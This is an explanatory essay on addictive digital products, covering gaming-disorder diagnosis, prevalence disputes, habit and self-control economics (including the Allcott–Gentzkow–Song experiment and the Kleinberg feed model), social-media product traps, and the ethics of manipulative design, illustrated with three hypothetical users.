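The objections about children mainly concern who should decide. The German trade association game complains that the same bans would apply to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Its British counterpart, Ukie, says that blanket restrictions take decisions away from parents. Article 14 lets parents decide about virtual currency, but Articles 15 and 16 do not let them approve a loot box or a pay-to-win purchase.

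Petrov cites reports that the text is unclear about how a game with both adult and teenage players should handle purchases needed to progress, and about whether switching off a currency would stop a child from spending a balance already in the account. King's president, Todd Green, says companies will struggle to tell whether ordinary features such as optional purchases are covered.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force. BEUC had asked for a ban on paid loot boxes and premium currencies for everyone, including adults. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that The European Lotteries, which represents lottery operators, wants lawmakers to exempt gambling, which the proposal does not currently exclude.

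## Illness, habit or enthusiasm: what psychologists count as addiction

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association moved gambling disorder into the same chapter of its manual as alcohol and drug addiction. Psychiatric Times' *Is video game addiction a disorder* notes that no other behaviour has that status. Psychologists disagree about whether games and feeds belong there too. When people cannot stop, some see an illness, while others see a strong habit or an absorbing hobby.

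### What the two manuals require

Clinicians diagnose mental disorders using two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Most of these disorders have no equivalent of a blood test or an X-ray, as *Problem Gaming* (2022) points out, so a diagnosis depends partly on what people report about themselves.

ICD-11 took effect in 2022 and includes gaming disorder. Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder* (2026) reproduces the current wording, which describes three features:

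1. The person has impaired control over gaming, for example over when to start, how long to play or when to stop.
2. Gaming increasingly takes priority over other interests and daily activities.
3. The person keeps playing, or plays more, despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in important parts of life, normally over at least 12 months. The definition does not specify a number of hours.

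DSM-5 lists "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition for further research, a group that also includes caffeine use disorder, according to the American Psychiatric Association. The proposed diagnosis requires significant impairment or distress and at least five of nine signs within a year:

- preoccupation with games
- withdrawal, such as irritability when unable to play
- tolerance, meaning a need to play for longer and longer
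- failed attempts to cut down
- loss of interest in other hobbies
- continued play despite knowing that it causes problems
- lying about how much one plays
- playing to escape a bad mood
- risking or losing a relationship, job or education because of games

As of late 2026, neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 lists social media addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's experts who reviewed the evidence for DSM-5 judged that only gaming had enough research behind it to list even provisionally, and the manual treats excessive social media use as a separate question. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University, says the lack of a recognised diagnosis makes it hard to separate excessive use from addictive use. She also reports seeing serious cases in practice, despite the missing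 diagnosis. Some researchers have proposed using ICD-11's residual category for other addictive behaviours to cover social media, but the WHO has not written criteria for that.

Ines therefore cannot have gaming disorder, however much sleep she loses. If she spent the same three hours on a game, a clinician would ask about her lost sleep and whether she could control her playing, and might well diagnose the disorder. Callum plays for longer but shows no sign of impaired control, so he would probably not meet the first ICD-11 feature even if he lost his job because of the game. Neither definition includes spending, so Ruth's $400 a month would count only indirectly, through debt or distress. A clinician worried about her draws might consider gambling disorder instead, and would then face the question that divided the Belgian and Dutch authorities.

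### When enthusiasm looks like a symptom

A keen chess player may think about chess all day, play more each year and get a thrill from winning. Charlton and Danforth (2007) asked in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing* whether such signs belong in a test for addiction. They surveyed 442 players of *Asheron's Call*, an online role-playing game, and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions people tend to answer similarly.

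The answers formed two groups. Charlton and Danforth call the first group core criteria: conflict with other people or with oneself, withdrawal, relapse after trying to stop, and the game's domination of the person's life. The second group, the peripheral criteria, consists of preoccupation, tolerance and euphoria. The researchers concluded that the peripheral criteria measure high engagement, which is not an illness.

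More players reported peripheral signs than core ones, which the researchers took as evidence that the peripheral signs come first. If so, some enthusiasts may later develop the core signs, but a single survey cannot show how many do.

*Validating the distinction between computer addiction and engagement* (Charlton and Danforth, 2010), a follow-up study of 388 players, found that personality traits such as low emotional stability accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in addiction scores but only 2 percent in engagement scores. This supports treating addiction and engagement as different things.

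Many questionnaires mix them. The seven-question Game Addiction Scale asks how often certain things have happened in the past six months, and "sometimes" is enough to count as a yes. Suppose Callum answers as follows.

| In the past six months | Type | Callum |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about playing all day | Peripheral | Yes |
| Spent more and more time on games | Peripheral | Yes |
| Played to forget about real life | Peripheral | Yes |
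| Others tried and failed to reduce his play | Core | Yes |
| Felt bad when unable to play | Core | No |
| Fought with others about time spent playing | Core | No |
| Neglected other important activities | Core | No |

Under one common rule, anyone who answers yes to four to six questions is a "problem gamer", so Callum qualifies. He doesn't qualify under a rule that counts only the core questions, because it requires at least two yeses and he has one.

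In *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction*, Brunborg, Hanss and colleagues (2015) applied both rules to 3,037 Norwegian players. The seven-question rule classed 217 as problem gamers, including 55 who, like Callum, had three peripheral signs and one core sign. It missed 51 people who had two or three core signs but too few peripheral signs to reach four yeses. The two errors nearly cancelled out in the total, even though they affected different people.

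Peripheral questions can raise or lower the count of addicted players, depending on the scoring rule. The seven-question rule classifies players as "addicted" only if they answer yes to every question, and only 22 did. Dropping the peripheral questions raised that number to 36, because some players had all the problems but not all the enthusiasm. Counting signs of engagement inflates prevalence when the rule requires only a proportion of the list, as DSM-5 does with five out of nine. Charlton estimated the inflation at 10 percent, according to Game Developer's *Research*.

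The DSM-5 list makes it especially easy to mistake enthusiasm for addiction. Ballou and Van Rooij (2021), in *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, cite a review that classes preoccupation, tolerance, lying and escape as probably peripheral. A player with all four needs only one more sign to reach the threshold of five. They also cite a study in which as many as 77 percent of the sample reported preoccupation. The DSM-5 requires impairment or distress, which should screen out contented players, but a questionnaire that only counts signs omits this requirement.

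Researchers disagree about which signs to drop. *Generalised Versus Specific Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems* describes Tao and colleagues' criteria for internet addiction, which require both preoccupation and withdrawal. The criteria also require at least six hours of recreational use a day for three months, which would exclude all three of our users.

Escape is also hard to classify as core or peripheral. In Ballou and Van Rooij's survey of 424 Dutch and Flemish players, the question about escape predicted low well-being better than any other single question, perhaps because people who play to forget their problems are already struggling. Adding the peripheral questions barely changed the overall link between gaming scores and well-being. The distinction between core and peripheral questions therefore matters more for deciding who is ill than for studying averages across players.

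Hours are a weak guide to either. *Predicting Video Game Addiction Through the Dimensions of Consumer Video Game Engagement* reports that players who met the core criteria in Charlton and Danforth's first study played about twice as much as the highly engaged group. But Ballou and Van Rooij found that weekly playing time explained little or none of the variation in well-being. Their participants averaged 23 hours a week, so Callum's 30 would not have stood out. In *Toward a delineation of the differences between high engagement and problem gaming*, Slack, Delfabbro and King (2022) used the same 30 hours as their threshold for recruiting frequent players, then divided them by whether gaming caused them problems.

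### How many people have gaming disorder

Published estimates of the prevalence of gaming addiction have run as high as 46 percent. *Internet Gaming Disorder*, a 2017 study by Andrew Przybylski and colleagues, contrasts that figure with a review's estimate of 3.1 percent. The reviewers considered their estimate unreliable because the underlying studies had not distinguished enthusiastic play from pathological play. Przybylski's surveys in four Western countries found that 0.3 to 1 percent of adults might qualify for a diagnosis.

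In a 2021 meta-analysis, Matthew Stevens and colleagues estimated the worldwide prevalence of gaming disorder at about 3 percent, or about 2 percent when they used only the studies with better sampling. The lower figure is more believable because people who volunteer for a survey about gaming are often unusually keen on it, but it still combines results from questionnaires with different cut-offs.

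The Norwegian survey shows how much the cut-off matters. Its 10,081 respondents included people who never play, and the same answers produce very different rates:

| Rule | Share of players | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all seven questions | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Yes to all four core questions | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Yes to at least four of the seven | 7.9% | 2.4% |

The highest figure is 36 times the lowest. A headline could accurately report either one if it included the population measured and the definition of a case.

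Prevalence estimates also depend on which diagnostic manual is used. *The gaming problem* cites a comparison in Mexico in which the DSM-5 criteria produced almost twice the prevalence of the ICD-11 criteria. In another study, the DSM-5 criteria identified everyone the ICD-11 criteria did, plus some others. Those others could be false positives, or the ICD-11 criteria could be missing people who need help. Researchers would need clinical interviews to find out which, because another questionnaire would have the same problem.

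### The dispute over the diagnosis

In late 2016, while the WHO was still drafting ICD-11, Espen Aarseth, a games researcher in Copenhagen, and 25 other scholars wrote an open letter asking it to drop gaming disorder. The *Journal of Behavioral Addictions* published the letter the following year. Przybylski and Van Rooij were among the signatories.

The letter argued that the research was of low quality, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drug and gambling addiction, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms or how to assess them. It also warned that a formal diagnosis could feed a moral panic, lead doctors to treat healthy children, and encourage researchers to look for confirmation of an illness when they should still be testing whether it exists.

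The journal published several replies. John Saunders and colleagues argued that patients were already seeking treatment for serious problems, and that health services need a diagnosis to plan and pay for that treatment. Joël Billieux and colleagues agreed that borrowed criteria could make healthy players look ill, but thought that strictly requiring functional impairment would prevent this. On their view, Callum would not be diagnosed as long as he functions well in daily life.

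The complaint about borrowed criteria is stronger against DSM-5 than against ICD-11, whose three features include neither tolerance nor preoccupation. The replies are also right that a condition can be real even if surveys measure it badly. But requiring impairment protects healthy players from misdiagnosis only if someone checks for it carefully, and most headlines are based on studies in which nobody did. A gamer who is failing exams because of depression may also meet the impairment requirement, although treating the gaming might not help the depression.

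Scholars have not reached a consensus. In a 2020 survey of 214 scholars reported by Psychiatric Times, 56.5 percent supported the WHO's diagnosis and 49.7 percent agreed with the DSM-5 criteria. Petry had earlier tried to settle the meaning of those criteria in *An international consensus*, but other researchers replied that the paper did not represent a consensus.

Critics make a similar charge against social media questionnaires. In 2021 Liam Satchell and colleagues took questions from well-known scales of social media addiction and reworded them to ask about spending time with friends in person. They tested the resulting "Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire" on 807 people, using the procedures researchers normally use to validate scales. The questionnaire passed, with answers that were stable after four weeks and correlated with personality in plausible ways. Under the usual scoring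 method, 69 percent of participants qualified as addicted to spending time with friends.

The parody works because thinking about friends, wanting to see them more and feeling better afterwards are normal. It shows that a scale can pass statistical tests without measuring an illness. It doesn't rule out addiction to social media, and a person who kept losing jobs to go drinking with friends would have a problem that the parody doesn't address. The percentage also depends on the cut-off, much as in the Norwegian table, and a stricter one would have made the result less absurd.

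### The habit account

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think most excessive use of social media is habit. In *Habits and the electronic herd* (2020), they argue that people first open an app for its rewards, such as news of friends, but once a habit has formed, cues such as boredom or sitting on the sofa can prompt them to open it even if they would rather use it less.

In a study of television news viewing that Wood published in 2007, students with weak habits watched about as much as they had intended to that week, while those with strong habits watched a fairly constant amount whatever they had intended.

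If this account is right, rewards should matter less to habitual users. Anderson and Wood (2023) tested this on posting in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*. They reanalysed the kind of Instagram data that Lindström and colleagues had used, covering 1,836 users and 1.4 million posts. Likes led occasional posters to post again sooner but had little effect on frequent posters. Because frequent posters post quickly by definition, the researchers also followed Facebook users in real time, measured how automatic their posting was, and found the same pattern. Habitual posters still said that other people's reactions mattered to them.

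A 2007 redesign of Facebook provided another test by making people's own and others' posts more prominent. Occasional posters then posted more, but frequent posters did not, although habitual users predicted that they would. The new layout seems to have disrupted the cues they were used to. An addict who craved the reward would presumably have worked around the change, but these studies did not measure craving, and posting is a different activity from watching.

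For their most direct comparison of habit with addiction, Anderson and Wood surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 American adults who used Instagram (summarised in Nature Asia's *Psychology*, 2025). Eighteen percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5 percent substantially agreed. Only 2 percent, or about eight people, had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction.

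The researchers suspect that the news media contribute to the gap. They found that American news outlets published 4,383 articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

Anderson and Wood then tested how the label affects people, in a study of 824 other users. According to Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025), a randomly chosen group first read that their use might be addictive, in language drawn from a US Surgeon General's warning, and reflected on it. The others answered the same questions without that introduction. The first group felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more. Anderson and Wood worry that people who feel powerless won't try simple remedies, such as turning off notifications or keeping the phone out of sight.

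The experiment is good evidence that the word changes how people feel just after hearing it. It did not test whether they then used Instagram more. The 2 percent figure, like the prevalence of gaming disorder, depends on a cut-off. The 18 percent figure is an overestimate only if people meant "addicted" in the clinical sense, and some may have used it in the everyday sense, to mean that they scroll more than they would like.

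The participants' average age was 44, and Natalia Martín-María of the Autonomous University of Madrid told Science Media Centre Spain that researchers should repeat the study with people aged 12 to 30. Age could well matter, because Turner and colleagues found that younger Twitter users adjusted their posting more in response to likes, while older users posted more out of habit. The psychologist Audrey Tang told The Independent that people who regard constant phone checking as normal may not recognise the harm it does them, and would then report too few symptoms.

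Habit and addiction may also be less distinct than the contrast suggests. *Predictors of social networking service addiction* argues that habits can develop into addiction when people use an app to cope with bad feelings. Even without addiction, a habit can be hard to control. Anderson and Wood's own review cites research in which students with stronger social media habits were less successful at limiting excessive use. Their account is better read as a claim about causes and remedies than as a claim that the use is harmless.

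Habit explains Ines's case well. Her cues might be the bed, the dark and the phone on its charger, and if habit is the main cause, charging the phone in the kitchen should help a good deal. Habit would be a poorer explanation if she got up at one in the morning to fetch the phone, or became restless and irritable on nights without it. Callum may log on at eight without thinking, but he also wants to. Ruth probably opens her puzzle game out of habit, but spending $400 takes many separate purchases, and whether those are automatic may depend on how many taps each one needs.

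### Harmonious and obsessive passion

The Canadian psychologist Robert Vallerand offers a way to describe Callum without starting from illness. In a 2003 article, he and his colleagues defined a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person likes, considers important and spends time and energy on. They distinguished two forms. In harmonious passion, people choose the activity freely and it fits with the rest of their lives. In obsessive passion, they feel compelled to do it, often because their self-esteem or acceptance by others has come to depend on it, and the activity conflicts with other things they value.

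Przybylski and colleagues applied the distinction to 1,324 video game players in 2009. Harmonious passion went with more enjoyment and more energy after playing. Obsessive passion went with longer play, less enjoyment and more tension afterwards. Players who had too little freedom, competence or close relationships in their lives were more likely to have the obsessive form. A single survey can't show whether unhappy people turn to games obsessively or obsessive play makes them unhappy.

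Callum's passion looks harmonious, since he enjoys the game and regrets nothing. But if he began logging on mainly because he feared losing his place among them, his passion would have become more obsessive, even if he still played 30 hours. A clinician counting symptoms might miss the change, and it wouldn't show in the company's retention figures.

Ruth could have either form. She might love collecting the items and budget for them, or she might feel unable to leave a set unfinished. Ines is harder to classify, because Vallerand's definition requires a person to like the activity and think it important. She may enjoy many of the videos, but someone who regrets watching them nearly every morning hardly seems passionate. Her complaint is closer to what economists call a self-control problem.

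## Use that people would not choose for themselves: the economists' account

Economists usually treat what people do as evidence of what they want. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy extended this approach to addiction. In their theory, using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, but the person foresees this and takes it into account. Past use builds up a stock of habit, which fades unless further use tops it up. A simple version is

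next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over.

On this account, heavy use alone does not show that anyone has made a mistake. The more Callum plays a game, the better he gets and the more his friends rely on him, so each evening of play makes the next more worthwhile. If he foresaw this and still wanted to start, he chose well by his own standards.

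The theory makes two testable predictions. People who learn that their habit will soon become expensive should start cutting back before the price rises, because a weaker habit will be easier to give up. People should also never pay to restrict their own future use, because they expect to choose correctly later.

### Planning thirty minutes and watching ninety

Many people do want such locks. Economists often explain this by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) made one formula for it standard:

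U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here U is how good a choice looks at the moment of choosing, u₀ is the enjoyment or discomfort it brings immediately, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what it brings in later periods. The number δ represents ordinary patience and discounts each later period a little more than the one before. The number β discounts all later periods by the same proportion, and when it is 1 there is no present bias.

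Suppose a viewer has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, because a day's delay hardly matters. Each half-hour of videos brings some enjoyment tonight and 8 points of tiredness tomorrow.

| Half-hour | Enjoyment tonight | Tiredness tomorrow | Weight of that tiredness tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Second | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8 | 4 |

At noon, both the enjoyment and the tiredness are in the future, so β halves both and doesn't affect the comparison. Only the first half-hour would bring more enjoyment than tiredness, so the viewer plans to watch for thirty minutes. By evening, the enjoyment is immediate and β halves only the tiredness. The second and third half-hours now seem worthwhile too, so the viewer watches for ninety minutes.

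By the viewer's preferences at noon, the planned half-hour would have been worth 2 points (10 − 8), but the actual evening was worth −2 (22 − 24), which is worse than not watching at all. A viewer who doesn't know about the bias will make the same plan tomorrow, while one who does might set a timer at noon or, if no timer works, delete the app.

### Paying people to stop, and letting them lock themselves out

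In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a randomized experiment to test for habit and self-control problems. They recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020, with a final sample of 1,933. Participants installed an Android app that recorded which apps they used. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a combined 153 minutes a day.

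A random quarter of participants learned that they could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, up to $150. The payments would start three weeks later and last for three weeks. During those weeks they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a 39 percent reduction. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the first three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes a day less in the next three, which is the evidence of habit formation.

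But participants barely prepared for the payment. Between the announcement and the start date, they cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day, mostly in the first half of the wait. In the second half, when preparation would have helped most, they made 12 percent of the reduction that Allcott and colleagues calculate fully forward-looking people would have made. They prepared this little even though they understood their habits well enough to predict quite accurately how much the payment would affect their later use.

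The researchers also gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so nobody could get more time that day by changing the setting. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could override this at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and a fifth group could not override it.

Participants were neither required nor paid to set a limit, but 89 percent set one strict enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 percent still had one in the final three weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. After trying the limit-setting tool for three weeks, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more, whereas Becker and Murphy's far-sighted user would have paid nothing.

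Participants with limits spent part of the time they saved on other phone apps, about 12 minutes a day. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. The payment raised a general measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, while the effect of the limits was too small to distinguish from zero.

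### Where the 31 percent comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. They calculated this figure from the experiment in three steps:

1. The payment shows how use responds to price. Charging people $2.50 an hour, in effect, removed 56 minutes a day, so removing a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour.
2. The limits show the size of the temptation. They cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, the same as a charge of about $1.09 an hour. In the model, people act in the moment as if each hour were worth $1.09 more than they had judged in advance.
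3. The persistence of the payment's effect shows how habit multiplies this. Each extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 0.49.

If people lost the temptation for good, their habits would weaken as well. The lasting reduction is therefore the direct effect plus 0.49 times the reduction itself:

reduction = 24.3 + 0.49 × reduction

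The answer is about 48 minutes, which is 31 percent of 153.

So half of the estimate depends on the habit step, and one result counts against that step. Under the model, the limits should have worked better over time as habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. The 16 percent reduction they observed directly is better supported.

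The calculation also assumes that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else. Without overrides, the limits would have cut use by about 53 minutes a day, so temptation may have been stronger than the estimate implies. But the surveys included steps for setting limits that matched people's stated ideal, and some people may have set stricter limits than they would have chosen unprompted.

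The sample was younger, more educated and more female than the American population, and weighting it to correct for this raises the estimate. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread across the major platforms. It did not single out TikTok, so it offers only indirect evidence about the kind of feed Ines uses.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to these results in a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*. They estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The average loss is modest, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of the benefit people get from a single platform are larger, ranging from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a product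 and still be much better off with it than without it.

The brief also offers a way to tell addictive features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. The same feature can be addictive for some people and engaging for others. Participants in the Netflix experiment, for example, disagreed about whether to leave autoplay off.

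### Two selves and one feed

A company that sees only what people do cannot easily tell these two kinds of feature apart. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show why with a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume that the company wants to make its users happy, so the problem does not depend on greed.

Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self simply moves on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It wants to continue with probability q after each item, until at some point it has had enough. The averages are

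session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

where v is the value of an item that the deliberate self wants and W is the value of doing something else with the same time. In both formulas, the first term covers the items the deliberate self wanted. The second covers the extra items the user sits through afterwards because the impulsive self keeps going.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The deliberate self then wants ten items on average, each worth 2 points more than the alternative. The company makes its feed steadily more tempting without improving it.

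| p | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | – | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions nearly triple while almost all of the benefit disappears. At a p of 0.96, the user would sit through 24 extra items and lose 4 points per visit, so the deliberate self decides not to open the app. Sessions are longest just before the user stops opening the app, when a visit has no net benefit. The model therefore predicts that the heaviest users will suddenly delete their accounts, which may puzzle companies.

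Better content could also have produced sessions of 29 items. If p were 0 and the deliberate self wanted all 29, the visit would be worth 58 points instead of 1. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length alone, but it could learn more by also counting how many people come back.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it. The same policy would serve the guests well if the bowl held salad, which is less tempting. They prove that maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users when little of the content is tempting and all of it has similar value. More tempting content can also be more valuable, and users then benefit from it up to a point. Features matter as well as content, since autoplay makes it more tempting to continue and a suggested break makes it less tempting.

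The model proves what can happen but includes no data on how tempting real feeds are. It also assumes that users know what a visit will be worth on average. Someone who underestimates p would keep opening the app even if every visit left them worse off, and the company would see no drop in use as a sign of the harm.

### Paying for everyone to quit

People with perfect self-control can also use a product they wish did not exist, because everyone they know uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap. In the summer of 2023, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Real payments could depend on the answers, and students had no reason to misstate their price.

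| Four weeks without the app | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user quits, and other participants at the university have been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

If researchers asked users only about quitting TikTok alone, they would conclude that the app was worth $55 a month to its average user. But that same user would pay $24 a month to be rid of it if everyone else quit too. In the researchers' framework, the $79 difference is the cost of being left out while others keep using it. Most students who didn't use the apps would also pay to have them switched off for everyone.

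Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that fear of missing out was the main reason people gave for using an app they would prefer did not exist. Among such users, 76 percent cited it for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok. Only 5 percent of respondents preferred a world without map apps, so the students were not simply hostile to technology.

The size of the trap is uncertain. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the apps more, though 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The TikTok answers are also hard to reconcile, since 60 percent of users would pay for a campus-wide break but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without the app. Some users may want a month off with their classmates but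 not want to abolish TikTok.

The campus-wide shutdown would also go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students were recruited, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a shutdown at about 45 percent. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that these doubts made their estimates too cautious, because students who thought the shutdown more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence.

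A timer does little for someone in such a trap, because cutting back alone means missing out. Groups would have to cut back together. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, to organise collective breaks, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea.

### Which self to believe

The self-control models give some of a person's preferences priority over others. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones. A sceptic could ask why someone's regret in the morning should count for more than their wish to watch the videos at midnight.

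In the worked example, regret is a poor guide to which viewing was worthwhile. By morning the enjoyment is over and only the tiredness remains, so the viewer may regret even the first half-hour, which was worth the tiredness it caused. Regret can also reflect upbringing. Someone who learned as a child that television is idle may feel guilty after a pleasant evening watching it.

A plan made in advance is a better guide to what is good for people, because the enjoyment and the harm are both still ahead. But people also make plans for the person they would like to be. They buy books to improve themselves and don't enjoy them, and at noon they may forget how much they will need to unwind that night. What they want at midnight could then be a better guide than the plan.

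The limits experiment answers part of this objection. Participants put a price on the tool after having it for three weeks, so their answers reflected more than a temporary mood. But many of them also overrode their own limits, and log data cannot show whether they were giving in to temptation or had a good reason to continue. The waiting times could help distinguish the two, since a wish to keep scrolling that disappears within two minutes was probably a passing impulse, while one that lasts through a twenty-minute wait is harder to dismiss. Allcott and colleagues are now analysing those differences.

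No experiment can prove that the judgement people make in a cooler moment reflects what they truly want. Still, if people choose their own limit and can lift it after a short wait, nobody else has to decide which of their judgements is the true one.

### Locks for Ines, Callum and Ruth

Ines's regret suggests a self-control problem, but an economist would also want to know what she intended. Suppose she planned to watch for half an hour, and so wanted only 60 of her 360 videos. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the night leaves her better off only if each of those 60 is worth more than six times as much as the sleep it displaced. Otherwise, she would do better to delete the app. A good test would be to offer her, at noon, a lock that closes the app after thirty minutes. If she keeps using the lock for weeks, the two and a half hours it saves are probably time she did not want to spend watching.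 But if she had planned to watch for all three hours because they were her only free time that day, her regret might just be tiredness.

Callum would have no use for a lock, so he fits Becker and Murphy's theory well, but he could still be in a collective trap. He would probably want a lot of money to leave the game while his friends stayed, but that would not show how much he likes the game itself. It would be more revealing to ask him the researchers' other question, which is how much he would pay, or want to be paid, for the whole group to take a month off. If he would pay, he may be playing mainly to keep his place in the group, but if he would want compensation, he values the evenings they spend in the game.

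The economists' test applies to Ruth's spending. If she would set a limit of $100 on payday but regularly spends $400, present bias could explain the extra $300, because the excitement of a draw is immediate and the bill comes later. A spending limit that she could raise only after a day's wait would help her keep to her plan. If she would set the limit at $400, she has no self-control problem in this sense, but she might still wrongly believe that a run of bad luck makes a win more likely, or lose track of what her gems cost. A spending limit would not correct either mistake, because she would set it using the same wrong information.

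## When influence on users becomes manipulation

If Ruth's game caused those mistakes, for example by pricing draws in gems so that she loses track of the cost, she has a complaint against its makers even if she can afford the bill and never regrets it. Some philosophers and legal scholars think addictive design is wrong because of what designers do to users, whatever condition the users end up in. According to an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University in Indiana, addiction is a plausible way to describe what social media companies do to young people, but there may be better explanations of how these companies wrong their users.

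One such explanation has four premises:

1. The design targets a known weakness in how people make decisions.
2. It works without the user's awareness, or against aims the user would stand by on reflection.
3. It serves the designer.
4. Influencing people in this way wrongs them.

If all four premises are true, the designer wrongs the user, even if the user is healthy and content. The argument combines ideas from several writers, who disagree most about the second premise.

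### Playing on a weakness for profit

Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, borrow the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of exploitation as using someone's weakness to advance your own ends. A basketball player who passes the ball while a defender is distracted does this, and nobody objects. Meeting the definition is therefore not enough to make an influence wrong.

Bhargava and Velasquez think that wrongful exploitation also involves disrespect, and they find it in how feeds adapt to each user. Unlike cigarettes, feeds change in response to data that users supply by watching, so the company gets people to help make the product harder for them to stop using. They consider this more insulting than paternalism, because a paternalist at least cares what is good for people, while the company acts as if their interests did not matter.

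That charge is too strong for companies that also rank posts by how they predict users will answer surveys, since these companies give users' interests some weight. Learning from users' data can't in itself be the insult either, because a feed uses the same data to find jazz for someone who loves it.

Most of the harms that Bhargava and Velasquez describe, such as lost sleep and neglected schoolwork, happen to people who are already addicted, so that part of their case does depend on the user's condition. They answer the objection that social media's benefits outweigh these harms by arguing that people could keep in touch without infinite scroll or unpredictable rewards. This is convincing for infinite scroll, which a company can simply remove, but less so for unpredictable rewards, which come with any feed based on guesses about what people like.

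The first premise also requires the weakness to be real, because a designer who targets a weakness that people don't have has only attempted to manipulate them. Sean Parker's admission that Facebook knowingly exploited a weakness is evidence of what its builders believed, but the experiments on near misses and on craving for TikTok found less than popular accounts suggest.

The third premise isn't necessary for manipulation. A fitness app that showed false heart readings to frighten people into exercising would manipulate them for their own good. Profit is more a reason to expect manipulation than a condition of it, and a subscription service has less to gain from manipulating users than a feed funded by advertising. Bhargava and Velasquez note that Netflix might even save on royalties and bandwidth if people watched less.

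### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to act for their own reasons, though manipulation can also cost people money.

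Secrecy matters on this account because people can adjust for an influence once they know about it. A dieter who sees a waiter bring over the dessert trolley knows what the waiter wants and can decide whether to give in. The dieter can't make that decision if the restaurant secretly pumps the smell of baking towards the table.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, has used some of the same methods as feeds. It has offered drivers their next passenger before the current trip ended, much as Netflix lines up the next episode. This may put pressure on drivers, but it isn't clearly manipulation in this sense because they can see it happening. Messages urging drivers to keep working would become manipulative if Uber secretly timed them for when each driver's bills were due.

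By the same reasoning, infinite scroll does not manipulate Ines, because she knows that the videos never run out. A notification at 11:30 p.m. might manipulate her if the company chose that time from a record of when she usually gives in and she doesn't know this.

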